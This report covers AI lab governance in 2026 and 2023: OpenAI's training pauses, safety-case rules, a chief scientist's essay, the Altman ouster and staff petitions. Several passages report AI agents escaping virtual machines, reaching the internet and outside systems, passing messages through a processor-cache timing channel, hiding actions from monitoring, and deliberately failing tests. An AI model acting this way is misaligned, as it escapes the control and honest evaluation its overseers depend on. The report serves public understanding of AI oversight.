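The broadest pause began around 20 September, after a configuration error let a research model reach the internet, where it queried a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any other use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, but OpenAI later said the configuration error triggered it.

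OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not tell the public that training had resumed, or on what terms, until it published *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October.

Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to escape the training environment. They broke out of the virtual machines that separate a model from the computer it runs on, moved between systems and reached the live internet. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, they also found a way to communicate with agents in other environments by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. One flaw they found was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web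 software uses. OpenAI fixed or reported the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and said it had found no easy way for an agent to reach the internet undetected.

OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. Agents that need to practise browsing use an "offline world" of stored web pages. The company says this will continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget pointed out that OpenAI did not describe those safeguards.

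OpenAI therefore resumed training mainly on the condition that the models could not get out. It did not claim to have made them trustworthy during the 11 days, and it gave the current state of alignment research as a reason to keep them offline. This is a sensible precaution if the barriers hold, but OpenAI's agents had just found several holes in them. Outside confirmation is also limited. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that they had found new vulnerabilities during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

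| Work OpenAI stopped | Period in 2026 | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | From about 20 July; jobs resumed one by one | A safer way to run code and a check of each job |
| RL training on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks after the attack | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| Astra jobs below the strictest security standard | From 7 August; many still paused on 18 August | A move to higher-security environments |
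| The largest planned frontier RL run | On hold on 18 August; restarted 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Training, evaluation and tool use with the most capable models | About 20 September to 1 October | Offline training, repaired flaws, better monitoring and shutdown systems |

### Anthropic's course

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report on its safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed those safeguards. The two companies had switched roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious in public. In February, Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to pause. Semafor then reported that the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

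Earlier in the year, Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. They did not have to break out to do this, because someone had given them internet access by mistake. The UK AI Security Institute also documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its cyber tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of them and Anthropic's Mythos 5 for most of the rest, Axios reported.

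On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. These measures do not strictly contradict the 14 August report, which was about whether to pause entire models. Anthropic stopped the activities most likely to go wrong. Still, the need to suspend those environments shows that its safeguards were not good enough for them. No public account credits the decision to Anthropic's researchers, and the incidents gave the company enough reason to make it.

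### The argument of "An Alien Mind"

Pachocki published his essay on 6 September, three days after OpenAI released Astra. He argued that labs are increasing models' capabilities faster than they are learning to predict and check what those models will do.

He starts from the view that AI is "grown more than designed". Researchers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, which produces a system too complex for anyone to understand fully. Large training runs are experiments, and their results sometimes surprise the people who run them. Training also improves easily measured abilities faster than others, so it is becoming harder to know exactly how capable a model is.

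Pachocki then divides alignment into two problems. Goal alignment is whether a model tries to do what someone has asked. Value alignment is whether it keeps to broader principles when instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. He worries more about value alignment in the long term, because more capable models will increasingly face situations their training did not cover.

Pachocki sees a weakness in each of the main training methods. A lab can reward a model for following written principles, which works well on average but depends on how many situations the training covers. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents refrained from deceiving people to get access but ignored other limits. A lab can also build on the good behaviour a model has absorbed from human writing. But if later training pushes the model hard towards difficult goals, it may learn to bend its apparently good reasoning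 to justify whatever achieves them. He thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

No theory predicts how a model will behave in new situations, so a lab has to observe it to find out. OpenAI does this mainly through chain-of-thought monitoring, which is becoming less reliable. Pachocki expects that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of developing their successors. He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

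He hoped that labs would slow down voluntarily until they had shared safety standards, but he did not call for an immediate stop. He wanted auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce those standards as conditions for further development. He also wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

Pachocki thinks the best argument for building much smarter models quickly is defence. He writes that AI systems will soon be able to break into all but the most secure infrastructure and could help people engineer pathogens, and that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to protect against both. Kahn called this reasoning circular, because it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Pachocki partly anticipated the criticism when he warned that defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness". A lab that slows down alone may leave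 defenders facing a rival's stronger model, but his argument is weaker if all the leading labs slow down, because that would reduce the threat as well as the defence.

### Running the research he wants slowed

As chief scientist, Pachocki directs the work he describes as dangerous. OpenAI's first priority is to build an automated AI researcher, and he writes that the company focuses on self-improvement because it is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". The Next Web found it odd that the man who runs research at "the company shipping fastest" was calling for a slowdown. It added that he was asking the industry to do voluntarily what OpenAI had done under duress.

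Pachocki distinguishes what one lab should do from what all labs should do together. He says directing OpenAI towards self-improvement does not mean he thinks a great acceleration is the right collective choice. These positions are compatible. The head of a fishing fleet can support a catch limit for everyone and still fish at full capacity until it exists, because stopping alone would cost the fleet its income without saving many fish.

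Another reason he gives for staying close to the frontier is that advances in alignment have often come with advances in capability. For example, researchers could not monitor chains of thought until they had models that reasoned in them. Someone who gave up frontier research might therefore lose access to the systems that the next safety method depends on.

The chief scientist of every other lab could give the same reply, and if each of them keeps going to remain at the frontier, nobody slows down first. OpenAI's experience that summer also weakens the simplest form of his claim. The company paused some of its most important training for a few weeks, but it still released Astra on 3 September and remained among the leaders. A pause long enough to make monitoring reliable again might remove it from the frontier, though.

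The essay would also be more convincing if it set a stopping point. Pachocki promised that OpenAI would hold back further scaling "as needed", but did not say which test result would require this or how long OpenAI would wait if its rivals continued. The perplexity limits he proposed in November only partly addressed this. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, doubted that companies could solve the problem among themselves. He told Axios in August that keeping humans in charge would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause", and that governments should stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems.

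### Safety cases for training

OpenAI came closer to a stopping rule on 28 September, when it published guidelines for the safety cases it wanted before any frontier RL run started or continued. Safety-critical industries have long used such documents, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan noted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that it would struggle to make its own as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each increase in capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

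Each safety case has to cover what the model learns, where it runs and how people monitor it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* described several of the measures. Agents and human reviewers look for faulty training tasks that a model could exploit for a high score. Staff track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which they would block the run. They use partly trained versions of the model to attack the environment that contains it, and store records of its activity in a form that nobody can alter. The guidelines apply only to RL training, not to internal or external deployment.

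For senior researchers, the rules about approval matter most. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gave this sequence:

1. The team that wants to run the training writes the safety case.
2. Another employee writes a "dissent report", which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
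4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time during training, the run pauses automatically. This is stricter than the 30-minute rule of August, under which OpenAI only expected staff to pause it.
5. If someone finds a flaw that could undermine the safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI begins a prepared plan to pause all the training it affects.

This would give the chief scientist and the head of safety a veto over training, which neither has over a launch under the Preparedness Framework. It would also strengthen the objection to Pachocki's position, since he could refuse to approve a run he thought irresponsible. The veto's strength depends on whether Altman can override it, which is unclear from the published summaries. The reviewers also work for Altman. But the dissent report at least makes it one employee's job to disagree, and to do so in writing, which is harder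 to forget than a remark in a meeting.

OpenAI said in September that it was putting the guidelines into practice. The senior leaders in charge of a run would answer directly for its safety case, including in their performance reviews, and the board's Safety and Security Committee could see the documents. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its findings, and employees could request the original records. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz was unsure the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI fully carried it out. By 18 November, OpenAI had listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced and acknowledged that its new requirements slowed releases.

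The outside evaluators it admitted that month could test part of the argument. Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months, according to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward models for undermining their developers.
- Demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
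- If a model did attempt it, its reasoning would give it away.

The last claim looks the most open to doubt, because OpenAI's monitors were poor at detecting Astra's deliberate failures on tests. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence. Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, before it can publish anything it learned from talking to employees.

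### Did researchers cause the pauses?

The incident is enough to explain the first halt. A company that finds its agents have broken into another business has to secure its systems, whatever its scientists think about the pace of progress. The two-week RL pause also followed the attack. OpenAI told Fortune that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but also said the incident had shown how urgent they were.

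The restrictions on Astra, by contrast, followed from the Preparedness Framework's rules for a model that might be Critical, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. There is no sign that the government ordered them. A White House official told Axios that the company had volunteered its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Researchers had helped write the framework and ran the tests that triggered its rules, so they influenced the decision without necessarily having to win an argument in August.

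Altman's own explanation is more consistent with senior researchers having influenced the pause. In an interview for *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), quoted by Mowshowitz, he said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was "a good time to slow down". If that was his main reason, somebody had to find the misalignment and convince him that it was serious. Pachocki is an obvious candidate. In July, before OpenAI announced the pause, he signed an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development. But he has not said that he asked Altman to stop any particular run.

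Fear of losing staff may also have affected the decision. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would leave without a pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Heidecke, Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal. If so, this would be influence through what Hirschman called exit. But Freedman was an outsider making a plausible guess, and no executive has said that retention was a factor.

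Others doubted that safety was the real reason for the pause. 刘 reported that some online commentators saw it as marketing, or wondered whether labs would start to cite safety when a training run had gone badly. Outsiders could not easily tell whether a safety reason was real. Astra's strong results make a bad training run an unlikely explanation for that model's delays, but nobody outside OpenAI can rule it out for the larger run. An invented safety problem would probably not have reassured OpenAI's investors, who were already disappointed with its growth that summer.

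The September pause is the hardest to explain by the incident alone. OpenAI's monitor had caught the model quickly, and the company had stopped the run responsible. It could have fixed the faulty setting and let everything else continue, but it paused all comparable work. The pause came two weeks after Pachocki's essay and eight days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his own call to pace frontier development. That timing is consistent with researchers having changed what OpenAI considered a proportionate response, but a simpler explanation also fits. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's agents had already escaped their test environments at least three times over three weeks that summer. After another escape, with regulators and the press watching, executives may have been unwilling to risk one more.

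Researchers probably had more effect on the terms for resuming work than on the decisions to stop it. Security engineers could have reopened the clusters after fixing the vulnerabilities, but in August OpenAI also asked for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and gave safety and alignment jobs first access to the new environments. Someone who understood the models had to propose these conditions, because they don't follow automatically from an attack on another company. OpenAI has not named the people who proposed them.

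## The 2023 attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive

In November 2023, Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and sat on the board that employed Sam Altman, the chief executive. He voted to dismiss Altman, who got his job back within five days. Sutskever's board seat gave him more direct power than the researchers who may have influenced OpenAI's pauses in 2026, because they worked under executives who could overrule them.

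Much of the evidence about those days comes from Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk accused the company's leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Sutskever gave a deposition in October 2025 and testified at the trial in May 2026. The court also saw video testimony from Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, and Helen Toner, a former director.

### A board of six

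In 2023 a nonprofit controlled the company that sold ChatGPT, and the nonprofit's board governed both. The directors had a duty to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. Microsoft and other investors had put in billions of dollars but had no vote on who ran the company. The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by agreeing in writing, without warning or a formal meeting.

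Three directors left during 2023, leaving a board of six. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the chairman and president, worked at OpenAI. The other three were outsiders with no shares in the company: Toner, Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo and technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Dismissing Altman required a majority of four, so the outsiders needed one insider's vote, and Sutskever's was the only plausible one.

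According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever had been waiting for a board on which most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had collected evidence against Altman for about a year. In the deposition, he said only that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and that "planning" was the wrong word because removal had not been feasible.

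### Sutskever's memo

Toner testified that the decision to remove Altman began partly with Sutskever confiding in her (Fortune, 2026). After further discussions, the outside directors, or perhaps D'Angelo alone, asked Sutskever for screenshots. Sutskever, who thought the directors should dismiss Altman, wrote a 52-page memo, accusing him on the first page of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it to the three outside directors in a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. He also wrote a memo about Brockman.

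Most of the screenshots, and possibly all, came from Murati. One part of the memo covered Altman's alleged misreporting of legal advice on whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Other parts had less to do with safety. Sutskever complained that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, then director of research, conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also accused Altman of subtly retaliating against Murati after she criticised him, and of failing to give Dario Amodei a clear answer years earlier, when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired.

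Sutskever's answers to OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy in the deposition showed that he had checked very little of this. He had written that the start-up incubator Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after speaking to OpenAI executive Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't ask Jason Kwon, the lawyer in the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, what Kwon had told Altman, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. The memo suggested that the directors speak to several colleagues, but he couldn't say whether they had. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

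Murati has confirmed the GPT-4 Turbo allegation under oath, as Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (2026). This makes the allegation more credible, but it isn't independent support for the memo, because Sutskever had relied on her. Her conduct is also hard to interpret, because she supplied the evidence, accepted Altman's job when the board offered it, and supported his return within days. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, thought her documents mostly made her own story more confusing.

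### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board had dismissed him. OpenAI (2023) said publicly that the board dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job, but gave no example. OpenAI described a "deliberative review process", but Sutskever later testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced.

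The board made Murati interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman, expecting him to stay on as president, but he resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE (2023) listed three more departures that day: Pachocki, researcher Szymon Sidor and Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating potential risks from AI. The first researchers to resign in this dispute were therefore opposing the chief scientist.

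Over the weekend, Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return, and the directors looked for alternatives. Sutskever testified that the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but he did not know which side had proposed it. According to reports at the time, the board approached Amodei and he declined. Sutskever remembered that Anthropic's leaders were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. He opposed the merger and said the other directors were much more favourable, Toner most of all.

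Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate. Murati and other executives wanted a new board, but the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

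On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. Eventually, 745 of about 770 employees (97%) signed it, including Murati and Sutskever, who was still on the board. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) quoted him as saying that he "deeply regrets" his role in the removal.

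The staff also had money at stake. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees can usually sell them only when the company arranges a sale. The dismissal put at risk a sale that the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion. According to a 2025 account quoted by Slashdot, some employees feared losing the chance to sell millions of dollars' worth of shares. In the same account, Sutskever began pleading with the other directors to reconsider once OpenAI seemed likely to fall apart.

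Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Brockman and Pachocki came back too, and the share sale later went ahead.

Sutskever has explained his reversal as an attempt to save the company. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* reported that he called his support for Altman's return a "Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt. He denied in the deposition that he had worried about losing his own shares. By the time of the trial they were worth about $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026), and he believed OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He therefore had reasons to avoid harming the company, and his criticisms of Altman are more believable because he confirmed them anyway.

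### How far safety was the motive

The board's stated reason for removing Altman did not mention safety. When Shear became interim chief executive, he wrote that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. WilmerHale's review for the new board later reached a similar conclusion. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman said that "interpersonal tensions" had built up and that OpenAI had not dealt with them early enough. He is hardly neutral, since the board had demoted him and Sutskever had written a memo against him.

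Sutskever also had a personal grievance, because Altman had reportedly reduced his role in October 2023 while Pachocki's was growing. The board was not simply divided between caution and commerce, either. Also in October, Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. At one point he told Altman he supported removing her from the board, but a few weeks later he and Toner both voted to remove Altman.

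Other evidence suggests that safety mattered. Sutskever testified that Altman's behaviour was not conducive to developing AI safely, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Geoffrey Hinton, who had taught Sutskever, said that people like Sutskever wanted to spend significant resources on safety, while people interested in profits, like Altman, did not (Fortune, 2024). The Superalignment team's trouble getting compute is consistent with Hinton's view, but he was an outsider to the dispute. Some reports in November 2023 linked the dismissal to Q*, a secret project on mathematical reasoning. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

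Toner's explanation connects the two motives. If a chief executive misreports which models have passed a safety review, the directors cannot supervise safety, whatever they think about the pace of development. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that some directors took the memos as proof that they could not trust Altman with a technology on which humanity's future might depend. Those directors saw dishonesty as a safety problem even when the lie was about a colleague's job.

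WilmerHale's conclusion can still be correct in a narrower sense. Nobody has reported that the directors asked OpenAI to delay GPT-4 Turbo or halt a training run before they dismissed Altman. They were deciding who should run the company. The crisis caused few visible delays apart from that of the GPT Store, a marketplace for customised chatbots that opened in January 2024 instead of November 2023. We can therefore learn very little from Sutskever's use of formal power about whether a chief scientist on the board could have stopped a particular model.

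### Why the board's authority was not enough

The directors did not legally have to give in. Altman and Brockman were off the board, and three of the four remaining directors still supported the dismissal after Sutskever changed his mind. But almost all the people who could build OpenAI's next model were threatening to leave. Microsoft had the chips and a licence to use OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued much of their work there. The nonprofit would have kept the name and the existing models, but would have had few employees to develop them.

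Sutskever testified that executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. OpenAI's structure gave her reasoning some support, since the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity and had no duty to preserve a company. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought that in November 2023 she was "definitely" not.

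This disagreement depends mainly on what the staff would have done next. The collapse of OpenAI might have slowed the development of AGI if they had scattered. But if they had moved to Microsoft together, they would have continued the same research for a company whose directors answered to shareholders, and the board would have given up its control without slowing the research.

Employees may have signed the letter without having examined and rejected the board's case. Most of them had only the board's one-sentence reason. Nadella, whose company was OpenAI's largest investor, testified that he "never got clarity" about the reason either, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Toner said in 2024 that employees had heard there were only two options, Altman's immediate return or the end of the company, and that many feared retaliation if they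 did not support him. Signing also became less risky as more people signed, because nobody had to resign first and OpenAI could hardly punish 700 people.

Secrecy made the dismissal possible but hard to defend. If the directors had consulted staff or investors beforehand, Altman would probably have heard and organised against them. Because they consulted almost nobody, they had no allies when he organised against them afterwards. They could have published the memo to explain their decision, but that would have exposed Murati as its main source and invited questions about how little they had verified. Sutskever did not foresee how employees would react. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had expected them to cheer. He denied this in the deposition, but said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

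Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion article, argued that venture capitalists and Microsoft controlled OpenAI regardless of its corporate structure. That gives the staff too little credit, because Microsoft's offer was a serious threat to the board only if the staff were willing to take it. Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that AI companies cannot be relied on to govern themselves under pressure to make profits, and that governments should regulate them.

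Employees could use the same collective power to demand caution. If 97% of a lab's staff refused to work on a model until it passed a safety test, the chief executive would have as little choice as the board had in 2023. Such a threat would be harder to organise, though. Altman's return protected the employees' share sale, while a delay for safety would probably cost them money. They would also need jobs elsewhere, and if they all joined a rival lab, the research they objected to might continue there. A smaller group could still succeed if its members had skills the lab could not replace.

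### The board after November 2023

Altman got only part of what he wanted. D'Angelo kept his seat, although he had voted for the dismissal. Altman and Brockman did not immediately return to the board, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Microsoft received a non-voting seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

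Taylor and Summers oversaw the WilmerHale investigation, which found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI announced these findings in March 2024, and Altman rejoined the board that month with three new outside directors, who had experience running companies, a foundation and a corporate legal department. OpenAI also set up a whistleblower hotline. It did not release a written report of the investigation, so employees could not compare the findings with Sutskever's memo. Sutskever had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but said he was too far removed from the inquiry to judge it.

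The new board formed a safety committee that can delay launches. Since the 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has owned only a minority of the company but can still appoint and remove its directors. The board can still dismiss a chief executive, but the chief scientist no longer has a vote. Pachocki, who had resigned in support of Altman, did not get a board seat when he succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist in 2024.

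## Open letters and petitions by lab staff

In November 2023, 745 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to quit, and the board gave way a day later. Most letters by lab staff contain no such threat. The signatories stay in their jobs and ask for a change, a form of what Hirschman called voice. An executive who ignores such a letter loses little immediately, so its effect depends on who signs it, what they request and how much the company would have to give up.

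### What a letter adds to a private objection

A petition shows staff and managers how many people share a concern. When a single researcher objects in a meeting, the manager can't tell how many colleagues agree, and the researcher may not know either. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that he signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that many people hold an opinion and each knows that the others do too. A researcher who knows that 300 colleagues share a concern can raise it without seeming eccentric, and an executive can no longer treat everyone who mentions it as an exception.

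Signing together also spreads the risk, as it did for OpenAI's staff in 2023, but somebody has to sign first. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that a group's behaviour can depend heavily on the first few people to act. In his example, one of 100 people will act alone, another will act once one person has, a third once two people have, and so on, so all 100 end up acting. If the second person needs two others to act first instead of one, only the first person acts, although the group's opinions have hardly changed. Organisers of a petition can avoid this problem by collecting names privately and publishing them all at once. They can also accept anonymous signatures, but readers learn little about the signatories' expertise from these.

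A letter can also turn a general worry into a request that someone has to grant or refuse. A more precise request usually attracts fewer signatures. Suppose staff write a letter asking a lab to stop a training run for three months. Colleagues who want a six-week pause, or would rather have better monitoring, may not sign. They could all sign a letter saying only that society "may need" to slow down, and so could people who doubt that the need will ever arise. But nobody could later accuse the lab of refusing, because that letter contains no request to the lab.

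### Project Maven

Later organisers most often cite the 2018 protest at Google over Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google had a contract for the programme, and in April employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the project and adopt a policy that the company would never build technology for war. About 4,000 of the roughly 85,000 employees at Google's parent company signed, including dozens of senior engineers.

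NewsGhana's *Hundreds of Google Staff Demand CEO Block Pentagon's Classified AI Access* recounted that Google declined to renew the contract after the petition and several resignations. Google also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons designed mainly to injure people. The decision not to renew is good evidence that staff had influence, because they objected to a specific contract and the company gave it up. Bad publicity probably contributed, but much of it was about the protest. The contract was small for Google, so the company could satisfy its staff fairly cheaply.

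The employees changed what Google did, but they did not stop Maven. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare* described a demonstration of Maven in March 2026, by which time the system could help the military choose targets and plan attacks. According to research the newsletter cited, Maven let 20 people do targeting work that had once required 2,000.

In February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind co-wrote the announcement. Staff had won the policy, but executives could change it without their consent.

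### "A Right to Warn about Advanced AI"

In June 2024, 13 people published a letter asking AI companies to protect employees who warn about the technology's dangers. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind, according to Robins-Early in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee who signed by name.

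The signatories argued that companies had "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight, as The Spokesman-Review reported. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding money a person has already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
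3. It will support open criticism and let current and former staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other ways of raising the problem have failed.

The fourth principle was the most demanding for companies, because it would have let staff decide in some circumstances that a public warning mattered more than confidentiality. But under the letter, staff were to use an anonymous reporting process first if an adequate one existed.

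OpenAI replied to the letter that it agreed rigorous debate was needed, and pointed to its existing channels, including an anonymous hotline. No frontier lab publicly adopted all four of the letter's principles. California later required large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting process, which covers part of the second principle, but many other people had also campaigned for that law. The letter gave legislators a list of protections to consider, and outsiders could check each one against a company's contracts and procedures.

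The letter had only 13 signatories, so it could not show how many lab employees agreed. Some signed anonymously, which suggests that fear of retaliation was one reason so few signed, since even asking for protection from retaliation carried some risk.

### Google's agreement with the Pentagon

In April 2026, Google staff tried to repeat the success of the Maven protest under much less favourable conditions. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic had asked for a clause against mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and in February the Defense Department barred the company from all the department's work. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified work soon afterwards, according to *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*, a Washington Post article reprinted in News India Times.

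On 27 April more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. NewsGhana reported that about two-fifths came from DeepMind and a similar share from the cloud division. Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026) reported that they included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents. The employees asked for a complete refusal because classified networks are cut off from the public internet. Google could not see what the military did with its models there, so it could not enforce a ban on particular uses.

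Google signed an agreement before the end of the month. The Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* reports that the agreement says the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but also that Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Google therefore has no way to enforce the stated intention.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to stop the company's deal with the Pentagon. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reported that he gathered more than 250 colleagues behind a petition. He also wrote a 25-page alternative to the deal, with contract language and oversight mechanisms, including measures to keep humans in control of AI targeting. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner recalled that experts in military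 and surveillance law praised the proposal. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. More junior employees gave it an initial review, but the senior staff never replied. Turner learned of the agreement from a group chat.

A Google spokesperson disputed this account, telling Business Insider that the company had been receptive to Turner's ideas (Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei* carried the statement in Romanian). Google also said it still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Both accounts could be true if managers listened to Turner but didn't act on his ideas. His proposal was more useful to executives than the petition in one respect, because it offered a position between refusing the contract and accepting the Pentagon's terms. But the Pentagon had already dropped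 Anthropic for requesting similar limits. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner anticipated the objection that the Pentagon would have refused his terms too.

Turner had hoped for help from Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. Dean had publicly opposed mass surveillance and, at Turner's urging, signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. In 2018 he and Hassabis had pledged not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Over lunch, Turner tried to persuade Dean to threaten to leave if Google signed the deal. Turner believes that Dean never made the threat and could have stopped the deal if he had, but this is a guess based on the lack of binding limits in the contract.

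Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Dean left in August to found a company with three other senior Google researchers. In a postscript to his essay, Turner cited Dean's account that Pichai had tried over several meetings to get the group to stay. Pichai's efforts support Turner's claim that Dean had leverage in April, but they don't show that Google would have given up the Pentagon agreement to keep him. No public evidence links his departure to the deal.

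Turner resigned on 9 June and published his reasons in July. His resignation came too late to affect the agreement, but it made the failed internal campaign public. He concluded that society cannot rely on well-meaning people inside companies and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws.

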